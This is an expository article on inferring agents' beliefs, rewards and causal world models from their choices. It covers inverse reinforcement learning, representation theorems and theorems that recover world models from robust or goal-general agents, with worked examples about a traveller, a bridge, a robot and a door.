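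### What the payments take for granted

The derivation assumes that the payments don't change the traveller's beliefs. But the traveller may take a bonus for finding the bridge open as evidence that it is closed. Suppose a bonus of 1 lowers the original traveller's belief after a good report from 0.8 to 0.75. Crossing is then worth 0.75 × 6 − 2 = 2.5, which is 0.5 more than before, so the observer will infer a belief of 0.5. The small drop in belief produces a large error because it also lowers the expected value of the original stakes of 5.

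The observer can check for this by also offering a compensation of 1 for finding the bridge closed, which should raise the log-odds by β(1 − b(S)). Together, the bonus and the compensation guarantee a payment of 1, so their separate effects should add up to the effect of removing a toll of 1. In the case just described, the sum would be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 rather than 1, as long as the compensation did not also change the belief. The derivation also assumes that the reports stay the same, but they might change if a toll-keeper heard about the bonus.

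A different problem arises if money is worth more to the traveller in one state than in the other. Suppose that the shops are on the far side of the river, so that a payment is worth 2 per unit to a traveller who gets across and 1 per unit to one who finds the bridge closed. Let this traveller have a belief of 2/3 after a good report and β = 0.6, and let it gain 6 from an open bridge and lose 2 from a closed one. Its log-odds after a good report are

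0.6 × (2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 2) = 2.

A toll of 1 lowers them by 0.6 × (2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1, and a bonus of 1 raises them by 0.6 × 2/3 × 2 = 0.8. So after good reports, this traveller responds to every toll and bonus exactly as the original does, although its belief is 0.67 rather than 0.8.

Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when an outcome's value depends on the state in which it occurs. Behaviour depends on the product of a state's probability and the value of what happens in that state, so halving one and doubling the other leaves behaviour unchanged. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, which derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, avoids this ambiguity by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. That is reasonable for many outcomes, but not for having an umbrella, which is worth more when it rains.

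In the bridge example, the second report helps the observer tell the two travellers apart. If the traveller who shops has a belief of 1/4 after a bad report and still has β = 0.6, a toll of 1 lowers its log-odds by 0.75, compared with 1 after a good report. The toll affects the original traveller equally after either report. This difference distinguishes the two only if the observer assumes that β doesn't depend on the report. Otherwise, the shopper could have β = 0.8 after bad reports and again match the original traveller throughout. That is plausible, since someone might take more care after bad news.

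### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Most agents make a series of choices, each affecting the situation they face next. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers an agent's rewards from such behaviour. Economists study almost the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. The same imbalance between data and unknowns appears in this problem on a larger scale. With ten possible situations and two actions in each, a decision rule consists of ten probabilities. The rewards, the agent's beliefs about where each action leads, and its discount factor (the weight it gives to the next period) come to about 200 numbers.

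Knowing an agent's beliefs and discount factor is not enough to identify its rewards from its behaviour. Suppose two people decide each day whether to set out for a certain town. One has no feelings about it either way. The other enjoys setting out, which is worth 4.5, but suffers a discomfort of 5 the next day, whatever they do in the town. If the next day counts for 0.9 of the present one, the discomfort counts for 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when deciding, so the two effects cancel and both people behave identically.

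The general version is called reward shaping. Pick any function h of the situation, and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s by

r(s, a) + δE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where δ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation and E is the average over where the action may lead. The agent receives an advance on h when it heads for a situation and repays it once there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour identifies the reward function only up to such changes, however rich the data.

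The ambiguity matters when the world changes. If floods turn back half of those who set out for the town, the person who enjoys setting out still gains 4.5 but now expects to lose only 2.25. That person will set out more often, while the indifferent person has no reason to change. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that explain existing behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in a new environment.

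Their most extreme case sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, which always fits the behaviour. In the bridge example, after a good report, crossing would have a reward of log 0.88 (about −0.13) and the long way a reward of log 0.12 (about −2.13), so the difference is 2, as it should be. On this account, the traveller has no view about whether the bridge is open and simply likes crossing after good reports.

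Researchers address the ambiguity by adding assumptions or experiments. A common assumption is that one action in each situation has a known reward, as the long way does at the bridge. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction online. The study sets the value of giving up the story at zero. They warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong value still fits the data perfectly. For experiments, they cite a proof by Cao and others that observing an agent in two environments can identify its rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. But the proof assumes that the observer knows what the agent expects its actions to do.

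Economists usually obtain those expectations by assuming that they are correct, which is called rational expectations. Suppose the bridge is open after 95 per cent of good reports and 40 per cent of bad ones, but the original traveller still believes the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. An observer who assumes accurate beliefs, and knows that β = 1, will conclude that v is about 2.2 and c about 1.5, instead of 3 and 2. The observer's model will fit the choices perfectly, but the observer will have mistaken the traveller's undue pessimism for a weaker interest in the bridge. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns of errors like this one, in which the estimated reward includes the effects of beliefs or constraints that the model left out.

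Recent attempts to infer beliefs and rewards together therefore use extra information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes an approach in which researchers first observe people on tasks with known rewards, to estimate how noisy their choices are or what they think their actions will do. In Rawat and Rust's example, researchers can safely assume that professional tennis players want to win. The researchers can then use those estimates to infer rewards on tasks where they are unknown. The paper itself proposes training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards. Both approaches depend on people being much the same in the two kinds of task, but someone who is careful in a laboratory game may be careless on the way to work.

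Some predictions don't require separating beliefs from rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that behaviour can identify some quantities that depend on an agent's rewards even when it does not identify the rewards. For example, an observer who knows that β = 1 can predict that a toll of 1 will cut the probability of crossing after a good report from 0.88 to 0.73, without knowing which of the two travellers is at the bridge. The observer would need to know which traveller it is to predict the effect of a bonus.

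### Goals or irrationality?

So far, we have assumed that the agent tries to get what it wants, apart from some noise. People also make systematic mistakes, and an observer who allows for these can infer much less from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of their rationality and bias. The observer knows the person's behaviour in every situation and has to split it into these two parts.

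Any reward function at all can fit, since some planner will turn it into the observed behaviour. Three splits are especially simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and the planner picks whatever is immediately most rewarding.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and the planner picks whatever is immediately least rewarding.

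Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the silly splits. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Given any explanation of the behaviour, a few extra instructions are enough to compute the behaviour from it and define that behaviour as what the person wants. The silly splits are therefore always about as short as the shortest explanation.

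This also weakens one defence of the traveller's beliefs, that they are more compact than an ever-growing list of memorised rules. A silly split's program can be almost as short as the original traveller's, because it can use the same five numbers to calculate what the traveller will do at any toll or bonus, and then label the result as the traveller's goal.

The two explanations predict the same choices but imply different ways to help the traveller. If the traveller wants to get across the river, a helper who knows that the bridge is closed should say so. If it values crossing after good reports as an end in itself, the helper should let it walk to the closed bridge.

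Reversing both the preferences and the choice rule in a correct explanation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Suppose a traveller has β = −1, v = −3 and c = −2. It dislikes open bridges, likes closed ones, and tends to choose whatever it likes less. Its log-odds of crossing are −[b(S)(−5) + 2] = 5b(S) − 2, the same as the original traveller's. A toll would reveal the negative β if this traveller liked money, because it would then cross more often when crossing costs money. If it also dislikes money, the toll makes it cross less often, as it does the original traveller. The toll-and-bonus method gets the right sign for β only because the observer assumes that the traveller would rather have money than not.

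Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative". They concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. An observer therefore has to state and defend some assumptions about goals or rationality. Some are easy to defend, such as the assumption that people welcome money. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, so the result is no reason to give up on inferring preferences.

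Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the silly ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the silly ones. Their reason is that a sensible account has to include many details about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. The problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture, since a correct explanation and its reversal are always about equally simple.

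### Preferences over interventions

We can also learn more by asking the agent to choose among interventions. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an invented people, the Aition, who perform a ritual before every dawn because they believe the sun would not rise without it. They have never missed a day, so nothing has ever contradicted this belief. A visitor who watched them could not tell the belief from a love of ritual. The visitor would learn more by asking what they would do if someone guaranteed the sunrise, because people who perform the ritual only to make the sun rise would then skip it.

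The theorem of Halpern and Piermont mentioned earlier uses choices of this kind to give conditions under which a person behaves as if they had a causal model. The person ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if growth is high, raise the interest rate, and otherwise lower it". Rankings that meet these conditions can be used to construct an SCM, a probability for each setting of the outside conditions, and a utility for each complete outcome.

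The construction relies on indifference. Suppose a person thinks that opening a bridge will switch on a lamp beside it. They should be indifferent between "open the bridge" and "open the bridge and switch on the lamp", because they expect the same result from both. Halpern and Piermont use the converse as a test. A person who is indifferent between the two counts as thinking that opening the bridge leads to the lamp being on. Given this test, the five axioms are as follows.

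1. **Cancellation.** Take two equally long lists of plans which, in every possible situation, call for the same interventions the same number of times, though perhaps in a different order. The person cannot favour one list all the way down. If each of its plans except the last is at least as good as its counterpart, the last must be no better than its own.
2. **Model uniqueness.** Once the outside conditions are fixed, the person considers only one starting arrangement of the variables possible. In effect, they are certain of the structural equations.
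3. **Definiteness.** After any intervention, every variable that it left alone has at least one value that passes the indifference test.
4. **Centeredness.** Setting variables to the values they already have does not affect the others.
5. **Recursivity.** Influence between variables never runs in a circle.

Halpern and Piermont prove that some SCM, probability and utility fit a person's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy all five. The proof uses an older account of counterfactuals by the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On that account, "if the bridge were open, the lamp would be on" is true if the lamp is on in the most similar situation in which the bridge is open. Bjorndahl and Halpern had already proved a representation theorem of this type in *Language-based Decisions* (2021). Halpern and Piermont use a person's indifferences to rank situations by similarity,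 apply that theorem, and convert the result into structural equations.

### How indifference hides an equation

Under the theorem, more than one SCM may still fit an agent's choices. Suppose the bridge is now closed and the lamp is off. Ada thinks the lamp comes on when the bridge opens, so her equation is lamp = bridge. Ben thinks the lamp stays off whatever happens to the bridge, so his is lamp = 0. Both value an open bridge at 1 and a closed one at 0, and neither cares about the lamp. They therefore rank every intervention the same way, so nobody can tell from their choices that they disagree about the lamp.

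Now suppose that each of them likes the lamp to be on and values it at an extra 0.1.

| Intervention | Ada's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Open the bridge | 1.1 | 1 |
| Open the bridge and keep the lamp off | 1 | 1 |
| Open the bridge and switch the lamp on | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Ada is indifferent between opening the bridge and opening it with the lamp on, and Ben is indifferent between opening it and opening it with the lamp off. We can infer an equation from each indifference.

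Halpern and Piermont's condition for a unique model, strong definiteness, requires that exactly one value of each variable pass the test after each intervention. If a model implies that the lamp will be on after an intervention, then forcing it on makes no difference, so "on" passes the test. When only one value passes, every model that fits the preferences must give that value, so the model is unique. The result covers only outside conditions that the person considers possible.

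They state that the model is unique if and only if strong definiteness holds, but the "only if" is slightly too strong. Suppose a lamp can be off, dim or bright, and is currently off. Someone likes off and dim equally and prefers bright to both. Forcing the lamp to be dim makes no difference to this person, so strong definiteness fails. Yet only one model fits, because someone who thought the lamp was already dim would value the plan "if it is dim, make it bright", and this person sees no point in it. Indifference causes real trouble in cases like Ada and Ben's, where it hides how a variable would respond to a change.

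### What remains hidden when the model is unique

Strong definiteness makes the causal model unique, but not the probabilities. The published version of Halpern and Piermont's paper, *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* (2024), uses the US Federal Reserve as an example. The Fed can set a high or a low interest rate, and does not know whether economic growth will be high or low. A high rate gives a utility of 2 if growth is high and 0 if growth is low. A low rate gives a utility of 1 in both cases.

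If the Fed thinks that high growth has probability 0.6, a high rate is worth 1.2 and a low rate 1. A second Fed might give high growth a probability of only 0.3, but count every payoff double when growth is high and 4/7 as much when growth is low. For this Fed, a high rate is worth 0.3 × 2 × 2 = 1.2 and a low rate 0.3 × 2 × 1 + 0.7 × 4/7 × 1 = 1. The two Feds also assign the same value to every other plan, because probability times weight is 0.6 for high growth and 0.4 for low growth in both cases.

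This is state-dependent utility again. Halpern and Piermont define utility on complete outcomes, which include the outside conditions, so their framework allows both versions of the Fed. They regard this as an advantage, since people often do care directly about such conditions. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern and colleagues say the earlier theorem shows that behaviour can reveal an agent's utility function and beliefs. That is right for beliefs about what causes what. But because utility can depend on outside conditions, an observer can recover the probabilities only by adding an assumption, for example that the Fed cares only about inflation and employment, and cares about them just as much whatever the rate of growth.

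The gap matters most when the agent is unsure how the world works. The second axiom requires certainty about the equations, but Halpern and Piermont explain that a modeller can represent doubt by adding an outside variable that acts as a switch. If the Fed is unsure whether interest rates affect inflation, the switch has one setting in which they do and one in which they don't. The Fed's confidence in each theory then becomes a probability over outside conditions, which its preferences don't determine. A modeller can therefore learn from those preferences which theories the Fed takes seriously, but not how likely it thinks each one is.

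### How much data the theorem needs

The theorem starts from a complete ranking of interventions and conditional plans, but an ordinary record of behaviour contains only one choice for each situation that arose. Even with three yes-or-no variables, the ranking is enormous. An intervention can leave each variable alone, set it to yes or set it to no, which makes 3³ = 27 interventions. A conditional plan assigns one of these to each of the eight possible arrangements of the variables, so there are 27⁸ plans, or about 282 billion. An observer could use the axioms to deduce most of the ranking from a small part of it, but that part would still have to include comparisons that would never arise in everyday life.

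Many of the interventions are also impossible to carry out. Nobody can offer the Aition a guaranteed sunrise, or the Fed a fixed level of employment whatever else happens. An observer would have to ask them what they would prefer and trust the answer. Bjorndahl and Halpern suggest that models of this sort arguably come closest to observable choice in preferences between actions, which is fair for actions that somebody could take.

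Exact indifference is hard to establish too. An indifferent traveller crosses the bridge half the time, but the observer would need about a million trips for the gap between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.501 to reach two standard errors. A person with a very slight taste for lamplight would be just as hard to tell from one with none. The theorem also covers only single decisions, and Halpern and Piermont leave plans with several steps to later work.

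Bellot and colleagues cite the theorem to support the idea that a causal world model can describe an AI system to the extent that the system's behaviour satisfies axioms of rationality. This condition is demanding. Researchers can put far more hypothetical choices to a language model than to a central bank, but they would still have to check that its answers matched its actual behaviour.

Other theorems start from different data. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, builds on Savage's framework, which separates the states a person is unsure about from the outcomes they care about. His axioms guarantee a single causal graph that matches the independences in the person's beliefs, with arrows from cause to effect. The graph does not include the functions that Halpern and Piermont's approach recovers. Alexander and Gilboa, whose work Halpern and Piermont mention, define causality by complexity, so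 a causal account is one that permits a shorter description.

Ellis and Thysen's *Subjective Causality in Choice* comes closest to describing an experiment that someone could run. It models a person who interprets data through their own causal graph. The observer shows the person many data sets and records how often they choose each action after seeing each one. Under the paper's assumptions, these frequencies are enough to identify the graph, the variable the person cares about and their preferences. An experimenter could do this with volunteers and invented medical records. Outside the laboratory, a person usually has only one body of experience, which their own earlier choices helped to produce.

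## When do an agent's choices reveal its model of the world?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from its behaviour and its beliefs about its environment. An observer who already knows what the agent wants can instead use its choices to infer what it expects to happen.

Suppose the original traveller has just seen a good report and can try to win a prize either by betting that the bridge is open or by entering a lottery with a known chance q of winning. If it prefers the better chance of winning, it will bet on the bridge when q is below 0.8 and enter the lottery when q is above 0.8. The value of q at which it switches is the probability it assigns to the bridge being open.

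The lottery provides a scale for measuring the traveller's belief. If the traveller could only choose between betting on "open" and betting on "closed", a belief of 0.6 would lead to the same choice as a belief of 0.8. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that this problem is general when agents see only part of their environment. Two environments can call for the same answer to every even-odds bet and still differ in their probabilities. Lotteries solve the problem by offering a range of odds. Given ten lotteries, with winning chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the traveller turns down eight, which gives an estimate of 0.8. For K lotteries spaced like this, the average squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is the average share of the best possible chance of winning that the agent gives up.

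As with the toll and the bonus, the method works only if the prize is worth the same whether or not the bridge is open. The traveller who shops across the river also switches at 0.8, although its belief is only 2/3.

The switch-point shows what the traveller believes about the bridge, which may differ from how often the bridge is actually open. If the bridge is open after 95 per cent of good reports but the traveller believes the figure is 80 per cent, the traveller switches at q = 0.8, and so chooses the lottery when q is 0.9 even though the bridge offers a better chance. If the observer knows that the traveller always picks the better chance, the switch-point is also the bridge's true frequency. The theorems below assume this kind of competence, so they recover how the environment actually works.

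### An agent that copes with any change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) use switch-points to recover a whole causal model. They start with an influence diagram that has one decision and one utility. The observer knows the utility function and the list of variables, which must include all common causes, but does not know the arrows or the probabilities.

Richens and Everitt treat the agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies. An experimenter announces a change, and the agent responds with a policy without any chance to practise. They compare this to a doctor who must make good decisions from the first day on a new ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The changes are "local interventions", which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by fixing it or swapping yes and no. The experimenter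 can also hide observations from the agent, or make one change with probability q and another otherwise.

For example, suppose the river's level affects whether the bridge is open. The traveller gains 3 by crossing an open bridge and loses 2 by trying a closed one, always takes the option with the higher expected payoff, and now gets no report. Engineers announce that they will use a dam to hold the water high and that, with probability 1 − q, they will also close the bridge. If the bridge would otherwise be open with probability r, crossing is worth

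q(5r − 2) − 2(1 − q) = 5qr − 2.

The traveller therefore starts to cross when q reaches 2/(5r). The engineers can repeat the experiment with the water held low and with the river left alone.

| What the engineers do to the river | Value of q at which the traveller switches | Inferred probability that the bridge is open |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the water high | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Hold the water low | 0.50 | 0.8 |
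| Leave it alone | 0.57 | 0.7 |

The bridge's chances depend on the level at which the engineers hold the water, so the graph has an arrow from the river to the bridge. If the bridge affected the river instead, the dam would make no difference to the bridge. If h is the probability of high water, the last row gives 0.5h + 0.8(1 − h) = 0.7, so h = 1/3. The observer learns all this from a single yes-or-no choice, and the traveller who makes it need not have seen the river.

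Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent responds optimally to all such changes, its policies identify the graph and joint distribution of all the variables upstream of its utility. The policies reveal nothing about a lamp that has no effect on the payoff. Conversely, an agent with the right causal model can work out the best policy for any of these changes.

Real agents fall short of the best policy, and their regret is the expected utility they lose as a result. Richens and Everitt show that when regret is small, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered graph may omit weak arrows. If the traveller's regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch at any point where crossing is worth between −0.1 and 0.1. An observer who treats the switch as exact will then estimate the first probability in the table at between 0.48 and 0.53. If the regret can be as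 high as 0.5, that range widens to 0.40 to 0.67, and the range for low water is 0.64 to 1. The two ranges overlap, so the observer can no longer be sure that the river affects the bridge.

The theorem also requires that no single decision is best in every possible environment, and that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff (crossing the bridge doesn't open or close it). Even then, it has exceptions of measure zero. For example, if the weather changes how much a payoff varies but not its average, an agent that maximises the average has no reason to respond to the weather. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and found that it could recover the causal model from simulated agents with limited regret.

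### An agent that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal's depth is the number of steps in it. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

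The observer's queries are goals that the agent can meet in two ways. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door with probability 0.7, and the observer wants to find this number. The robot must push the door ten times in all, and it can succeed in either of these ways:

- press a red button first, and then have the door open at most k times;
- press a blue button first, and then have the door open more than k times.

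The door opens more than six times with probability 0.65, so at k = 6 a competent robot presses blue. It opens at most seven times with probability 0.62, so at k = 7 the robot presses red. The observer subtracts a half from the value of k at which the robot switches to red and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The observer can make this estimate from the robot's button choices alone, without watching it push the door.

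For a transition with probability P and goals of depth n, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A hundred pushes make a goal of depth 201, because each push takes two steps (getting to the door and getting the result) and the button takes one. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.048. A much worse robot, with δ = 0.9, has almost the same bound if its goals are ten times as deep. Agents can still be ignorant of rare events, because the bound can be larger than the probability itself. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 201 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the probability.

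An agent that pursues goals only for the next step reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best. Its choices would be just as good in any world where all actions had the same effects. With longer goals, repeated attempts provide a scale for measuring the probabilities, as the lottery did in the bridge example.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. In each query, the agent chose between a run of successes and a run of failures. For example, the robot might have to choose between opening the door r times in a row and failing to open it once. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, the chance of a single failure is 0.3. The robot would choose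 the run of openings at r = 3, since 0.7³ is 0.34, and the single failure at r = 4, since 0.7⁴ is 0.24. These two choices place the probability of opening the door between 0.68 and 0.72.

| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

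Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well for agents that did well on average. Using goals deeper than about 50 hardly reduced the error, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. With deep goals, the method seems to have recovered what the agents believed, including their mistakes.

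The agents in this test planned with an explicit model that they had learned from experience, and the method successfully recovered this model from their choices alone. But the test provides little evidence about agents built without such a model, where recovering one would be more surprising.

Richens and colleagues also point out that pursuing many goals in one environment takes less causal knowledge than adapting to changes in it. An agent with many goals must know how today's state and its own action affect tomorrow's state. It doesn't need to know whether today's high water caused today's bridge closure or the two merely tend to occur together, which it would need to know to cope with a new dam.

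### Weaker assumptions

The 2024 theorem applies only when a decision does not change the world in ways that affect its payoff, but most decisions do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their result covers, for example, a factory robot that moves around and changes the products it handles. They also give conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model. An observer can then use that model to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

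*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. At one half the method fails, because a robot could choose its button by tossing a coin, succeed at least half as often as the best robot, and reveal nothing about the door. The extended theorem gives a looser guarantee. For the door with 100 pushes and δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.048 to about 0.074. Cifuentes also proves that, for deterministic agents, simple choices between a run of successes and a run of failures are enough. The error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

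The extension to partly hidden environments is odder, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so the agent only needs knowledge to choose the right button. After that, it can wander at random until it has happened to push the door often enough. Cifuentes notes that such an agent could achieve a goal without realising it, and that the result might fail if delay were penalised. It would also fail if the goals concerned what the agent observes, since an agent that always sees the same thing could do perfectly well without knowing any of the probabilities.

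Nayebi avoids this oddity by using bets on future observations, and requires only that agents do well on average. The results also apply to memory. Suppose two equally common histories end with the same view of the river, but the bridge is open with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent that can't tell the histories apart wins half its even-odds bets, while one that can tell them apart could win 90 per cent. An agent that does much better than half must therefore keep some record of which history occurred. Nayebi also shows that even perfect answers to these queries do not determine counterfactuals, as was true of the traveller's single crossing.

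### Does the agent contain the model?

The title of the 2025 paper makes a stronger claim than its theorem, which shows that an observer can calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's policy. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, says that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model at all and, if so, how. Richens and colleagues likewise say that their result does not show that the agent uses a model to plan.

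An agent that uses a lookup table could satisfy the theorem's conditions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With about 100 values of k for each, the observer needs about 200,000 queries. The agent could answer them all perfectly by storing the right first move for each and then acting at random, as in Cifuentes's proof. An observer could extract an accurate model from this table, although nothing in the agent would predict what a door will do. Whoever filled in the table must still have had the information, which is what the theorem establishes. As with the traveller's memorised rules, a table is a less plausible explanation if the agent also handles goals nobody prepared it for, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

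Competence is also hard to check without already knowing what the method is meant to reveal. If an observer let the robot carry out its goals and counted its successes, the same trials would show directly how often the door opens. The method is most useful when there are other grounds for trusting the agent, such as a long record of success at similar tasks. Richens and colleagues hope to use it on AI systems that can operate in environments people do not yet understand.

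To learn what an agent believes, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. This suits the traveller with mistaken beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has a model and that the observer knows the agent's utility.

A search that halves the range of k with each query needs about seven queries per combination, or 14,000 in all, which is manageable for a small simulation. But this assumes that each answer shows the agent's policy exactly. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments the 2024 method needs if each one shows only a single action that the agent may have chosen partly at random. People would also have to understand and believe thousands of announcements about dams and bridges, and respond nearly optimally to each.

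### Whose variables are they?

The observer writes the queries, so the recovered model is expressed in the observer's terms. Suppose a traveller divides days only into good and bad ones for travelling, and has learned that half the days are good when the dam holds the water high. This traveller would switch at q = 0.8, and the observer would recover an arrow from the river to the bridge, even though the traveller may have no separate idea of a bridge being open.

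Levine asks whether two models that make the same predictions must have variables that translate into each other, or whether an alien mind could use concepts that people cannot express. Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents", which the survey describes, gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two such models must translate into each other, at least approximately. Nayebi proves a related result about memory. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers any distinction that the bets don't require, their memories are the same except for how they are labelled.

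Real agents probably remember much that no test requires. Several of the agent's memory states would then correspond to "open", so an observer might be able to translate the agent's memory into "open" and "closed" but not translate those labels back into particular memory states. This hardly affects predictions of how the traveller will respond to news about the dam, but it matters a great deal when trying to change the traveller's beliefs directly.

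## How far does behaviour in one setting predict choices in another?

An observer can recover an agent's causal model by announcing many changes to its environment and recording how it responds to each. More often, the observer has a record of the agent's behaviour in one setting and wants to predict what it will do in another. For example, a hospital that has watched an AI system choose treatments for its patients may want to know what the system would choose for patients who also take a second drug. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much the hospital can infer from such a record.

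In this setup, the AI has a subjective structural causal model and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer can measure the utility and has unlimited data on what the AI saw, what it did and what happened next, including some trials of every decision. The observer knows neither the AI's model nor the true one.

The observer also needs a link between the record and the AI's model, and Bellot and colleagues use an assumption they call grounding. An AI is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d,

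P̂_d(V) = P_d(V).

Here V is the set of all variables, P_d is their true distribution when the decision is d, and P̂_d is their distribution in the AI's model. A grounded AI knows how each treatment turns out among the patients it has dealt with, perhaps after long training by trial and error, but it can still be wrong about what would happen if something other than the treatment changed.

The preference gap between two decisions is the difference between their expected utilities in the new setting, according to the AI's model. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. Different models can fit the same record of the AI's behaviour but give different gaps. If decision d has higher expected utility than decision d* in every model that fits the record, the observer can rule out d*. An AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly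 predictable if only one remains.

### Two models of the same patients

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI chooses between decision 0 and decision 1 for each patient. The patient's blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1, and the outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient does well. Patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can observe. The last two columns show what two possible models predict if a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1.

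| Type | Usual Z | Usual outcome under decisions 0 and 1 | First model, Z fixed at 1 | Second model, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share doing well | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The two models agree about everything in the record, so an AI with either one is grounded and chooses decision 1 for ordinary patients. For patients who take the second drug, decision 1 is better under the first model, by 0.8 to 0.2, but decision 0 is better under the second, by 0.8 to 0.4.

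To find the lowest possible gaps, start with the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure is 1 anyway. The drug changes nothing for them, and the record shows that all of them do well under decision 1 and half do well under decision 0. Nobody has seen the other 60 per cent with a blood pressure of 1, so any number of them might do well. The share of all patients who do well is therefore between 0.4 and 1 under decision 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 under decision 0. This gives

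lowest gap for decision 1 over decision 0 = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4,

lowest gap for decision 0 over decision 1 = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

The record helps a little, because it shows that the AI's preference for decision 1 over decision 0 must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. The observer still can't rule out either decision, because that range includes both negative and positive values.

The AI may not choose decision 1 for patients whose blood pressure is 1 only because of the drug. Decision 1 works for every patient in the record whose blood pressure is 1, but those patients may differ in other ways from these, and the AI may have its own view about what the differences are.

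### When an observer can rule out a decision

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let p be the share of patients whose blood pressure is already at the value the drug will fix, and let s and s* be the average utilities of d and d* among them. If the decision doesn't affect blood pressure, the observer can rule out d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

p(s − s*) > 1 − p.

The left side is the advantage observed in the record, and the right side is the share of patients for whom the record has no relevant data. In the example, the advantage is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the unseen share is 0.6. Since s − s* can't exceed 1, the condition can hold only if more than half the patients already have the new value.

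An AI may also see some context c, such as the patient's symptoms, before it decides. Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for this case. When the decision doesn't affect c or blood pressure, their condition simplifies to

P(c, z)(s − s*) > 1 − P(z),

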